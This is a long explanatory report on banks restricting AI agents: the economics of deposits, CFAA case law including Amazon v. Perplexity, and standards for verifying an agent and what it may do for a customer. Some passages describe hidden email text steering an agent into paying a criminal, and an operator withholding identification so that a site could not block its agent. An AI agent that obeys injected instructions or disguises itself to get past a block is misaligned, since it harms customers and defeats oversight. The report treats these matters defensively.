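Critics suspect that banks block outside agents to protect cheap deposits. Banks have partly confirmed this by telling regulators that agents might move customers' idle cash elsewhere. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that assistants might automatically shift such cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%.

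JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, equal to 16% of their liabilities. If they had to pay 3% on all of it, the annual cost would be

$1.6 trillion × 0.03 = $48 billion

The published figure is $47 billion, presumably because the unrounded total is closer to $1.57 trillion. Albu reports that $47 billion is close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. Interest is tax-deductible, so at the 21% federal tax rate their profit would fall by about $37 billion, which is closer to two-fifths.

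Even that probably overstates what agents would cost. Businesses own a good part of these deposits, and a consumer's assistant can't move them. Households also need to keep some money on hand for bills. If the banks had to pay 3% on a quarter of the total, the cost would be $12 billion. But a bank that raises its rate to keep customers who would otherwise leave may end up paying it to those who would have stayed.

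From the customers' point of view, the banks' losses don't justify a block, because customers would gain most of what the banks lost. Sløk's stronger point concerns lending, which banks fund with cheap deposits. A money-market fund or another bank will lend out the money that leaves a checking account, but some borrowers might pay more.

The speed of withdrawals is the more serious concern. If millions of customers use the same few agents, those agents could all move deposits on the same day in response to the same rate change, and a bank that has lent the money for years cannot call it back overnight. US rules already restrict weaker banks' use of brokered deposits, which third parties place on savers' behalf, partly because such money tends to leave quickly. This risk would justify capping how much an agent can move in a day, but not blocking agents altogether.

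A block also would not keep deposits in place for long if customers could easily move them in some other way. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* gives two examples that predate AI agents. By 2017, users of the Chinese service Yu'e Bao had put $268 billion of idle cash into its money-market fund. Raisin, a savings marketplace that operates mainly in the EU and UK, has placed more than $80 billion with over 250 banks. An app with read-only access could tell a customer that she has $5,000 idle, and she could move it herself. Christoph Stegmeier, of the consulting firm Simon-Kucher, expects banks to need other ways to keep savings, such as loyalty programmes that affect customers' loan rates.

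How a bank treats agents' transfers to a customer's own savings account at another bank would help to separate fear of theft from a wish to keep deposits. Such transfers carry little risk of theft, provided the bank has checked that the account is hers, but the bank loses the deposit. A bank worried only about security could allow them before any others, perhaps after one approval from the customer. None of the institutions in the table is reported to have done so. Schwab's controlled route instead lets clients trade through an AI model, and they may lose money doing it, but their assets stay at Schwab. That is equally consistent with a fear of theft and a wish to keep the assets.

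### Consent from the customer, refusal from the site

A bank that finds an agent in a customer's account might sue the company that runs the agent, usually under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. It is unclear whether a customer's consent makes an agent's access authorised when the bank has not consented.

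In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Facebook. Power ran a service that gathered people's contacts from several social networks in one place. One of its promotions triggered messages to users' Facebook friends. The users had agreed, but Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop. The court held Power liable for continuing after the letter. It compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can turn him away despite the friend's permission to open the box.

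The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA. A bank relying on *Power Ventures* would therefore be wise to write to each agent's operator, since a clause addressed to customers may not put the operator on notice.

The same court reached a different result for an AI agent on 4 August 2026. Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the user's computer. When a user asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay away. The core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a user agent string that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, in March 2026. The appeals court suspended the order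 and then cancelled it.

Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the CFAA applies to people and organisations and that the assistant is a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the tool's help. Perplexity received screenshots and returned instructions, but its servers never communicated with Amazon's. Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there had assumed access without discussing it. He added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts should resolve doubts in favour of the accused, and that on Amazon's reading ordinary users might be committing a crime by helping Perplexity gain access.

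McCarthy (2026) welcomed the outcome in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, having called the lower court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents. But the ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary order and one set of facts, and the court left open whether an operator with more control over its agent could count as gaining entry itself. The case went back to the trial court in California. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) discussed the appeal decision in September, and no later ruling appears to be public.

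A bank's case against an agent's operator depends a lot on where the browser runs. An agent working in the customer's own Chrome closely resembles Comet, so a bank would probably lose on the same reasoning, at least in the western states. A remote browser is closer to *Power Ventures*, because the operator's machines send requests straight to the bank, and an operator such as Meta may also hold the password. Meta could still argue that the customer is accessing her own account and that Muse is her tool, and Smith's worry about criminalising users would apply to bank customers too. No court seems to have decided such a case.

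A bank would at least have better evidence of harm than Amazon did, because it could point to the money in the account. Smith was not impressed by the claim that the assistant might pick a worse price or delivery method, and only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site.

These cases decide when a site can sue an operator, but they don't oblige the site to admit anyone. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon blocked Muse in September, weeks after losing, having first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant. US banks can also block agents from their own websites, subject to whatever rights customers have to their data.

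### Competition

Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The court did not rule on that accusation, but it found that an order against Comet would impair consumer choice.

Similar objections apply to the banks. JPMorgan is building a product called Smart Cash that sweeps idle money, much as it fears outside agents will do. Schwab introduced its assistant, Charley, a few weeks before Wurster described the block. Colliander notes that several of the largest banks tightened their terms while building their own assistants. A customer whose bank has blocked Muse may settle for the bank's assistant, which is unlikely to recommend a competitor's savings account.

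US antitrust law probably does little to stop a bank from blocking outside agents. A company acting alone can generally refuse to deal with a rival unless it has monopoly power, and no US bank is close to that nationally. An agreement between banks to keep agents out would be much more serious, and four firms did announce restrictions within a week. But Dimon and Wurster both spoke on quarterly earnings calls, which large financial firms hold at about the same time, and all four firms had just seen Muse launch. Each had reasons to act alone, and nobody appears to have produced evidence of an agreement. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, so they seem unlikely to bring an antitrust challenge for now.

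### Who gets through and who is shut out

A bank can block agents immediately, without a new standard, a change in the law or the operator's help. Blocking works best against agents that are easy to recognise, which are often the ones a bank should worry about least, because criminals won't identify theirs. It also gives other operators a reason not to identify their agents, and Perplexity did not identify its agent to Amazon.

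Whether a block reduces losses depends on what the customers it turns away do next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recognisable agent causes a loss for one customer in 1,000 each year and an unrecognisable one for three in 1,000. If the bank blocks the first kind, some of its users will give up on agents and others will switch to the second kind. The block reduces losses only if

s < a / b

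where s is the share who switch, a is the loss rate of the blocked agent and b that of its replacement. Here the limit is one in three. If hidden agents were no riskier than the others, a block would always help a little. If they were ten times as risky, it would backfire once more than a tenth of the customers switched. Wurster's impression that clients have little interest in agents suggests that few would go to the trouble at the moment. But AI is already the main financial tool of 37% of "power users", according to PYMNTS, and these are the people most capable of finding an agent that their bank won't notice.

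The bank also loses information. While Muse logs in openly, the bank can study how often it makes mistakes and which customers use it. The bank can't do this once those customers switch to an agent that looks like Chrome on a laptop.

Blocking agents does the most harm to customers who rely on one because they cannot easily use the website. They can phone the bank, visit a branch or go back to giving a relative the password, which the bank also forbids. Read-only sharing lets them check a balance but not pay a bill. Detection errors also block some people who use no agent but browse in an unusual way. None of the banks has published figures on either group, so nobody can yet weigh this harm against the thefts that the blocks prevent. A bank could reduce the harm by offering a phone line that takes payments without a long wait, or by letting customers appoint a helper with a separate login,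 as Wells Fargo does.

### The position in December

None of the five institutions that announced or reportedly imposed restrictions in October appears to have lifted them by early December. Most changes since October have been to account terms, which cover agents that log in despite the restrictions.

Several executives told Mills they need a middle ground. Officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorise agents to make payments and who is liable when a payment goes wrong. Bank of America is writing rules on liability with agent developers, and Dimon described JPMorgan's ban as lasting until its own protective tools are ready. Neither bank appears to have given a date.

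## Proving which agent is acting and for whom

A bank that blocks every outside agent shuts out well-run agents along with those used by thieves. If agents could prove who they are and whom they act for, the bank could admit some and refuse the rest. The cryptography for this is published and well tested, but most of the rules for applying it to AI agents are still drafts.

### Five things to prove

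*'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, told a conference in September that financial firms need to know who an agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it. A bank that is about to move money needs to know slightly more: which software is making the request, which company answers for it, which customer it is acting for, what she allowed it to do, and whether this request is within those limits.

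The industry calls these checks "know your agent", after the know-your-customer rules that require banks to identify the people who open accounts. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov argues that an agent should be authenticated, authorised, auditable and aligned with regulatory and ethical standards. Software can check much of the first three. For the fourth, a bank would have to test the agent and monitor what it does, because no certificate can show that an agent will behave well.

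The table shows which of the five questions each existing mechanism answers.

| Mechanism | Which software | Which company | Which customer | What she allowed | Is this request within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth (the operator signs each request) | If each product has its own key | Its web address | No | No | No |
| Delegated access token (the bank issues it) | Yes | Yes, if the operator has registered | Yes | Roughly, through the scope | The bank checks the scope |
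| Signed mandate (the customer signs it) | Yes, by its key | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, for amounts and payees |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Yes, through Visa's registry | Partly | No | No |

### Signing each request

With Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs the requests its agent sends to websites. Meunier and Major (2026) describe the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

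The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a list at a fixed place on its own website. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but making one requires the private key.

Suppose the agent is about to submit the $240 payment to the plumber. The software adds a few lines to the request, and a careful version would contain these parts:

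| Part | Value | What it tells the bank |
|---|---|---|
| `@method` | POST | The agent is submitting something, not just reading a page |
| `@authority` | bank.example | The signature is for this bank and no other site |
| `@path` | /payments | The signature is good only for the payments page |
| `content-digest` | A short code calculated from the form | Any change to the payee or amount breaks the signature |
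| `signature-agent` | operator.example | Where to find the operator's public keys |
| `created` | 1796464800 | Signed at 10:00:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| `expires` | 1796464860 | Worthless one minute later |
| `keyid` | A code for one key | Which key on the operator's list to use |
| `nonce` | A random string | The bank can refuse the request if it has seen this string before |

The agent's software writes these parts out as a fixed text, reduces the text to a number called a digest, and signs the digest. In RSA, one of the signature methods the draft covers, signing is arithmetic with remainders. In a toy version, the operator publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. If the digest is 5, the signature is

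5⁷ mod 33 = 78,125 mod 33 = 14

The bank looks up the operator's keys, rebuilds the text from the request it received and works out the digest for itself. It then raises the signature to the published power:

14³ mod 33 = 2,744 mod 33 = 5

The two digests match, so the bank accepts the signature. If someone had changed $240 to $2,400 on the way, the digest might have come out as 8, and the check would fail. (Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the secret number from the published ones.) The bank also compares the two times with its own clock. It can save the operator's keys so it doesn't have to fetch them for every request.

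A payment needs this careful version, but the draft requires much less. An operator can comply by signing only its own address, the website's name and the two times. Because that signature doesn't cover the page or the form, somebody who copied it from a balance check could attach it to a payment at the same bank until it expired, and Meunier and Major recommend only that it expire within 24 hours. They made signing the form's contents optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A bank can refuse a request and reply with a list of the parts it wants signed, and for payments it should ask for all of those in the table.

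A second easy mistake for a bank is to look up saved keys by their code alone. Suppose a criminal publishes his own key at his own address, and the bank saves it after an earlier visit. If he then sends a request that names Meta's address but is signed with his key, the bank will find the key, confirm the signature and record the request as Meta's. The draft therefore requires the bank to look up the address and the key together.

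Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because the draft has no way to cancel one at once. The operator can only take the key off its list, and each bank keeps accepting the key until it next refreshes its copy. The draft's sample list lets banks keep a copy for a day. A bank can refresh more often, and probably should for payments.

If the operator's website is down, the bank may be unable to check an agent's signature. Meunier and Major advise treating this as a separate result, neither verified nor invalid, because an outage isn't evidence about the agent. Otherwise, one operator's outage could lead the bank to treat every agent from that operator as suspected fraud.

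Even a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at operator.example signed the request. It doesn't establish "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized", as Meunier and Major write, and it doesn't identify the customer. A thief could open an account with a reputable operator, store a stolen bank password there, and send the bank properly signed requests. Meunier and Major left customers out on purpose, because a key that belonged to one person would let every website recognise her.

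### A token that names both the customer and the agent

In open banking, a company already receives an access token after the customer agrees on her bank's own website. That token shows which company is asking and which customer agreed. Most such tokens use OAuth, a family of standards that also provides a way to name the agent. This method, called token exchange, has been an IETF standard since January 2020 and is meant for any software that acts for someone.

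Once the customer has given her permission, the operator holds a token that represents it. The agent has a second token that proves its own identity. The operator sends both to the bank's token server and asks for a new one for a single job. The server checks that the customer's permission covers this agent, which the first token can state in a field called `may_act`. It then issues a short-lived token that might contain the following:

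| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | bank.example | The bank issued the token |
| `aud` | payments.bank.example | Only the payments service should accept it |
| `sub` | customer-4821 | The customer on whose behalf the agent acts |
| `act` | bill-agent at operator.example | The party that is acting |
| `scope` | payments.create | It may make payments |
| `exp` | 1796465100 | It expires at 10:05 |

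The token's `act` (actor) field identifies the agent. Without it, the token would name only the customer, and the payments service would record the payment as her own. The standard's term for this is impersonation, and sharing a password has the same effect. With the field, the bank can set lower limits for the agent than for the customer, list the agent's payments separately on her statement, and cut off the agent without affecting her login. A thief who has only her password can't easily get such a token, because the bank would ask for her second factor before recording her permission. He would have to trick her into approving his agent on the bank's own page.

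When one agent hands work to another, the new token names the second agent as the current actor and keeps the first as a nested record. The bank bases its decision on the current actor. The standard leaves it to the server whether each hand-over must narrow the permission, so a poorly configured server could let the second agent do as much as the first. The IETF draft *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026) would set rules that each hand-over must meet relative to the one before.

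An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it, which makes the operator's servers a tempting target. An IETF draft of July 2026 would use signed requests to tie the token to a key, so a thief who copied the token would also need the private key to use it. The bank would then receive the software's signature and a token that names the customer in the same request.

The scope in the example is also too broad, because `payments.create` would let the agent pay anyone any amount. Rich authorization requests, another published part of OAuth, replace the single word with details such as "up to $300 to this account". An OpenID Foundation standard lets a bank send an approval request to the customer's phone while the agent works elsewhere. According to the IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), no specification yet defines how these pieces fit together for AI agents. The draft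 attempts to provide one. A bank and an operator could agree on their own combination today, but an operator working with 50 banks might have to support 50 combinations.

### Mandates that the customer signs

A token records what the bank believes the customer allowed. With a signed mandate, the customer signs the limits herself, so anyone in the payment can check them later. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, made the idea widely known. In its first version, a customer who is present signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. If she will be away, she signs one that sets conditions the agent must meet. A third mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

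Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) develops the same idea in more detail, using a chain of three signatures. PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys* reports that Mastercard aligned Verifiable Intent with AP2.

The firm that issued the customer's card signs first. Its signature confirms who she is, identifies a key on her phone or laptop, and lasts about a year. She uses that key to sign the mandate, which lists her limits and identifies the agent's key. A mandate for a purchase she will not supervise lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs the purchase it has chosen, and its signature expires after about five minutes. Whoever checks the payment follows the chain back from the agent's signature to the mandate and then to the card issuer. If the customer confirms the final price herself, the agent doesn't sign, and her mandate lasts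 about 15 minutes.

Mastercard designed this for card purchases, but the plumber's bill illustrates how it would work for a bank transfer. Suppose the customer signs a mandate allowing payments of up to $300 each to account 5178 for 30 days.

| What the agent submits | Comparison with the mandate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $240 to account 5178 | Within both limits | Paid |
| $2,400 to account 5178 | Above $300 | Refused |
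| $240 to account 9034 | Wrong payee | Refused |
| $290 to account 5178 | Within both limits | Paid, although the bill was $240 |
| $240 to account 5178 again | Within both limits | Paid twice, unless someone keeps count |

Dynamic linking couldn't catch the case in the third row. A dynamic-linking code matches the payment to what the customer saw on her phone, whereas a mandate matches it to what she decided beforehand, when no hostile invoice was involved. The mandate protects her only if the account number in it came from her or from an earlier payment. If the agent drafted the mandate after reading the invoice, she may have signed a mandate containing the criminal's account number.

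The last row shows a more general weakness in signed documents, which can't keep a running total. Thirty daily payments of $300 would satisfy the mandate and cost $9,000, so the mandate also needs an overall cap, and the bank has to track spending against it. If a customer's agent uses accounts at two banks, the banks may not see each other's totals.

A computer must also be able to check the limits. In Mastercard's example, a customer asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. The software can enforce the price and the shop, but under the draft, details such as brand, colour and size are information only, so the agent could buy a child's racket and still satisfy the mandate. Banking instructions are often easier to check. Gorelov imagines a customer who wants any balance above $2,000 moved into savings each day, and the bank can check that exactly because it knows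 the balance.

Mandates also suit payments because they put a fixed rule between the agent and the payment system. Gordon cites an April note in which the International Monetary Fund pointed out that an agent may answer the same request differently each time, while payment systems depend on predictable rules. The mandate would block a payment of $2,400 however the agent arrived at it.

A mandate would also help determine who pays for a mistake. A bank that receives only a password can truthfully say it didn't know what the customer wanted. If it holds a mandate for $300 and sends $2,400, it can no longer say that. But the payment might still count as authorised under Regulation E. Mastercard's specification doesn't cover disputes or compliance with payment law, and a mandate doesn't replace strong customer authentication in Europe.

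### What the card networks add

Cryptography can tie a request to an address, but it can't establish whether the company at that address is reputable. The card networks offer to make that judgment for merchants. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes signatures, built on the same IETF standard as Web Bot Auth, that let merchants recognise agents Visa has approved. The merchant checks the signature against Visa's registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The request can also show that the agent intends to buy something, whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and how she will pay.

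Mastercard's Agent Pay has similar parts, including registration for agents and payment tokens that stand in for the card number. Banking Exchange's *Citi & U.S. Bank to Pilot Mastercard’s AI Payments Service* reports that Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders would be the first to try it. So Citi, which refuses to let outside agents log in, has been willing to let them pay by card when a card network has registered them.

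JPMorgan Chase makes much the same distinction. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported in November that the bank was blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them. A card number typed by an agent gives the bank as little evidence of which agent is acting, and for whom, as a password does. But in the same month, Kinexys, the bank's blockchain unit, was testing agents with signed mandates.

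In that test, an agent acting for Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, managed a euro account in Frankfurt and could request currency exchange when the balance ran low. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, explains that a Kinexys agent first verified the other agent's identity and authority, then compared the request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. The Kinexys agent could carry out the trade, pass it to a person or refuse it. Allowing it to pass requests to a person is sensible, because many honest requests will fall just outside a limit.

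The test was easier than the problem banks face with customers' agents. Hong (2026) reports in *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증*, an article in the Korean outlet iNews24, that the transfers were simulated between hypothetical subsidiaries. Hyundai Card designed the scenario and the agent's permissions, and Kinexys developed both the agents and the identity checks, so the agents were easy to recognise.

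Visa's pilot with two business-payment firms, BILL and Billtrust, moves real money. When a buyer's agent starts to pay an invoice, Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agent, and BILL then completes the payment. Somebody has approved the invoice before the agent acts, and both platforms have agreed to take part. Visa (2026) announced in April that it had also signed up 13 card issuers in Singapore to test payments that agents start.

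All of these schemes cover purchases, invoices or corporate treasury. None of them helps a bank recognise an agent that logs in through the ordinary login page with a customer's password, though a bank could use the same signatures there if operators agreed to send them.

### Published standards, drafts and announcements

Companies often describe these projects as if they were finished. By early December 2026, they stood at quite different stages.

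| Work | Who is behind it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on web requests | IETF | Published standard, 2024 |
| Token exchange with the `act` field | IETF | Published standard, 2020 |
| Approval requests sent to a phone | OpenID Foundation | Published standard, 2021 |
| Web Bot Auth | IETF working group | Draft, 1 September 2026 |
| Delegation rules for AI agents | Individuals at the IETF | Several competing drafts |
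| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard | Draft, version 0.1 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Company specification, in live use in a pilot |
| Identity guidance for agents | NIST | Concept paper, February 2026 |
| Shared know-your-agent approach | Visa, Mastercard and Ant International | Announcement, September 2026 |

Web Bot Auth is the furthest along of the drafts because an IETF working group has adopted it. The group had hoped to hand over its specifications by the end of April 2026, but the current text is numbered as its first version and expires in March 2027 unless replaced. The group is also considering a Signature Agent card (IETF, 2026), a small file in which an operator would state its identity, its agent's purpose and how many requests to expect.

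*Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, *Agent Delegation Profile* and *AIP* (2026) are all individual IETF drafts. Anyone can submit one, so a draft's existence doesn't show that the IETF supports it. *AIP* would link each agent to a named human. The three proposals overlap, and a bank that built on one now could easily pick the wrong one.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons, concluded in an October 2025 white paper on agent identity that existing standards work reasonably well inside one organisation but leave gaps when agents cross between many, as a customer's agent does at a bank. The FIDO Alliance began working on agent identity in 2026, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, but does not appear to have published a finished specification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments early in 2026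 on how to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST cannot bind banks, but US regulators and auditors often treat its guidance as good practice.

Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, which each have their own protocol, announced in early September that they would jointly explore ways to work towards common principles, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. The work covers payments in Singapore and runs through a platform that the country's central bank convenes. It builds on a July white paper about safeguards for financial agents, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) summarises. The companies have so far promised only to talk, but a merchant or bank that accepted one network's approved agents might eventually accept all three firms' agents.

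A J.P. Morgan executive told This Week in Fintech that the bank is designing its controls to fit the emerging standards, but that adoption is early and the specifics are not final. The published parts of OAuth are the safest foundation for a bank that wants to start now, since most of the draft standards build on them.

### When the agent is genuine but wrong

Suppose hidden text in an email causes the customer's agent to pay a criminal. The agent is still the same software, from the same company, with the same key and a valid token, so every signature will pass verification. *AIP* puts prompt injection outside its scope and offers only quick revocation once somebody notices. That helps if the agent makes a series of bad payments, but not if it makes one large one.

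A signature doesn't show that the agent understood its task either. If the customer asked it to pay the plumber's final bill and it paid the earlier quote, the request would still be genuine and probably within her limits. Visa's *AI agents and security* says that identifying the software is not enough, and that someone must also check the agent's permissions and the payment details.

Verifying an agent limits the damage from its bad decisions only if the agent also has narrow permissions. A verified agent with access to the whole account could be more dangerous than an unverified one, because the bank may relax its other checks.

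### Agents that don't sign

Signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognise them. They point out that most web requests are unsigned, so a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or software.

Signing would still help the bank find thieves indirectly, by raising their share of the unsigned agents. In the earlier example of a million logins, 4,950 are by honest customers' agents and 50 are by thieves' agents, so thieves account for 1% of the agents. If four in five honest agents signed and no thief's agent did, 990 honest agents and 50 thieves' agents would remain unsigned, and thieves would account for 4.8% of the unsigned agents. If 99% of honest agents signed, that share would be about half, and the bank could reasonably refuse any unsigned agent it detected. The bank therefore gains little from signing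 until nearly all honest agents do it.

Thieves can use commercial agents too, and they will soon do so if banks treat signed agents more leniently. A bank should therefore accept the signature only as proof of which software is acting, and require its own token as proof that the software is acting for the customer.

Operators also need a reason to sign their agents, and they have none if a bank blocks every agent it recognises. Banks would have to offer something in return, such as fewer interruptions or the ability to pay approved payees. They could also announce that they will admit signed agents for a few low-risk tasks, like reading balances, and see which operators sign.

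### Software on the customer's own computer

An operator can guard a private key fairly well on its own servers, but the customer, other programs and malware can all reach a key stored in a browser extension on the customer's laptop. If every copy of the extension held the same key, one person could extract it and sign as that operator from anywhere.

The operator could keep the key on its servers and have the extension request a signature each time. But the operator would then have to verify that each request came from its real extension, which is difficult for much the same reasons that it is for the bank. Phones partly solve this with built-in hardware that helps verify that an app is genuine. Desktop browsers have no widely used equivalent. Google proposed one in 2023 and dropped it within months after critics warned that site owners would use it to shut out browsers they didn't like.

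A customer may also run an open-source agent with no operator behind it. The bank could let her register the agent's key under her own login, much as she might add a new phone. The bank would then know that the agent is hers, which matters most for theft, but it wouldn't know how good the software is, and no company would be responsible for it if something went wrong.

In both cases, the agent can skip all this and use the session the customer has already opened. A bank can't make an agent on her laptop sign anything, so it should not trust any open session more than it would trust a person who might be an impostor.

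### Who decides which operators to trust

The bank still has to decide whether operator.example deserves access. A dishonest operator can abandon an address with a bad record and set up a new one. *Agent Delegation Profile* assumes that some trusted party has vouched for the agent, but does not specify who.

A large bank such as Schwab or JPMorgan could examine a dozen operators and keep its own list, but a small credit union probably couldn't, and a new operator would have to apply to thousands of institutions. Card networks can do the vetting once for everybody, which is cheaper, but that gives Visa and Mastercard power over which AI companies can do business. They also earn fees when people pay by card instead of by bank transfer. Participants in planning the IETF's work warned against creating new choke points like this.

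Europe already has another answer, which is to license payment firms. A public licence comes with a right of appeal, but it takes a long time to get and is weak evidence of whether an agent is easy to fool. A bank could reasonably combine these sources, for example by giving a licensed or registered operator basic access and raising its limits as it builds up a record. Payment firms have suggested something similar for agents, with continuous monitoring of each agent's transactions, in the Visa, Mastercard and Ant announcement on Business Wire.

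### Identifiers that follow the customer

If the customer's agent carried the same identifier everywhere, her bank, her pharmacy and a shop could compare records and discover that they were dealing with the same person. A key is worse for her privacy than a cookie, because she can't delete it from their files and a match can't be a coincidence. Meunier and Major recommend using keys that stand for a company or a role, changing keys regularly, and not signing details that would let sites link a person's activity.

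Tokens need a customer identifier, but it can be different at each site. OpenID's sign-in standard already lets a service give each website a different code for the same person. Verifiable Intent splits the transaction details, showing the shop the basket and the card network the payment, and links the two with a shared reference number.

An agent's operator sees every site the agent visits and every payment it prepares, even when signatures hide the customer from everyone else. A bank that accepts agents only from a few approved operators will concentrate that information in a few companies, so it should ask what they do with it before approving them.

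## A separate channel for agents

A bank that can verify an agent still needs somewhere to receive its requests. The website customers use is poorly suited to this, because after login the bank treats every request as the customer's and allows anything her account permits. Some brokers have built a separate channel for agents, and North American banks and technology firms are discussing a common version. No bank appears to run a channel with all the parts described here, but open banking, corporate treasury systems and the brokers each use some of them.

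### From registration to the stop switch

The bank first registers the company that runs the agent (the operator). The operator gives its legal name, publishes the keys the bank uses to verify its signed requests, and names someone the bank can reach at any hour. The bank and the operator also agree on what the operator will pay if its own failure causes a loss, a question payment law mostly leaves open. The bank gives each of the operator's products its own identifier, so it can set different limits for a bill-paying agent and a general assistant.

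Registration becomes expensive if every bank does it alone. If 1,000 banks each register 12 operators, they need 12,000 agreements. A shared list would need 1,012, one for each bank and operator. At a July webinar recapped by FDX (2026), the North American data-sharing standards body, Sean Estrada of the payments company Stripe warned that separate lists of trusted agents at each institution would work badly at scale and make the service worse for consumers. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, asks whether a central body should require agents to have an identity, much as regulators require firms to identify their customers.

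The customer gives her consent in the bank's app, as in open banking, and can accept the powers the operator requests, reduce them or refuse. The bank should ask for something the agent can't supply, such as her fingerprint, and ask again whenever the permission expires or the operator requests more powers.

FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), an exploration brief from April, gives a hypothetical case that shows why customers should be asked again for consent. A customer tells an assistant to connect her account to a budgeting app and "keep it connected". The assistant renews the consent a year later and approves access to her investments six months after that. Three years after her instruction, nobody has asked her about either decision.

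Once the customer agrees, the bank records the permission and issues short-lived tokens under it. Each token specifies the account, the permitted actions and payees, the maximum amount and the expiry time. The bank keeps the running total, since a token can't. If a request falls outside the permission but might still be what she wants, the bank runs a step-up check, in which it shows her the details in its own app and waits for her fingerprint.

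The bank logs every request with separate fields for the customer, the agent and the operator, along with its decision and the rule behind it. The customer's statement can then list the agent's payments apart from the customer's own. Only the operator has a record of what the customer told the agent, so the bank and the operator need a shared reference number to match their records in a dispute.

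The customer can revoke one agent's access in the bank's app without changing her password or cutting off her other agents. The bank then refuses that agent's requests and cancels any of the agent's payments that the bank hasn't yet sent. The bank also knows the exact minute she revoked access, so she doesn't need a screenshot to prove it. But revocation can't erase data the agent has already collected. FDX points out that an agent may have turned six months of transactions into summaries in its memory, which are harder to find and delete than a database record.

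The bank also needs a way to stop all of one operator's agents at once, for example after a researcher finds a flaw like the one in Muse. It does this by rejecting every token it issued to that operator, which doesn't lock customers out of their own accounts. The stop matters even when each customer has set a low limit. If 40,000 customers each allow $300 a month, one operator's agents can move $12 million a month. The bank can watch for patterns that no single customer could see, such as the same unknown account appearing as a new payee for 500 of them in one afternoon. A stop would leave some bills unpaid, so the bank should tell customers immediately which payments were waiting.

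### Household bills up to $300 a month

Suppose the customer lets an agent pay her household bills. Payments Dive reports that people use agents' payments mainly for repeat and low-value purchases, subscriptions and bills, so banks could reasonably start here. She sets these limits in the bank's app:

| Limit | Her setting |
|---|---|
| Account | Her current account, not her savings |
| Actions | Read the balance and recent transactions, pay bills |
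| Amount | $150 per payment, $300 per calendar month |
| Payees | Her electricity, water and internet companies |
| Time | Six months, then she must renew |

The customer picks the payees from companies she has already paid, so the agent never supplies an account number. If it did, the number might come from a forged invoice.

Under a calendar-month limit, a hijacked agent could spend $300 on 31 January and another $300 the next day. A rolling 30-day limit would prevent this, but on 5 March it would still include the bills she paid on 5 February, so the agent might not have enough allowance left for the new ones. The calendar month is good enough here because the money can only go to three companies that already bill her, and an overpayment would normally become a credit on her next bill.

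#### A normal payment

By 5 December, the agent has paid the internet company $55. It then finds a $110 electricity bill in her email. The operator obtains a token and sends the bank a signed request with the payee, the amount and a reference number unique to this bill.

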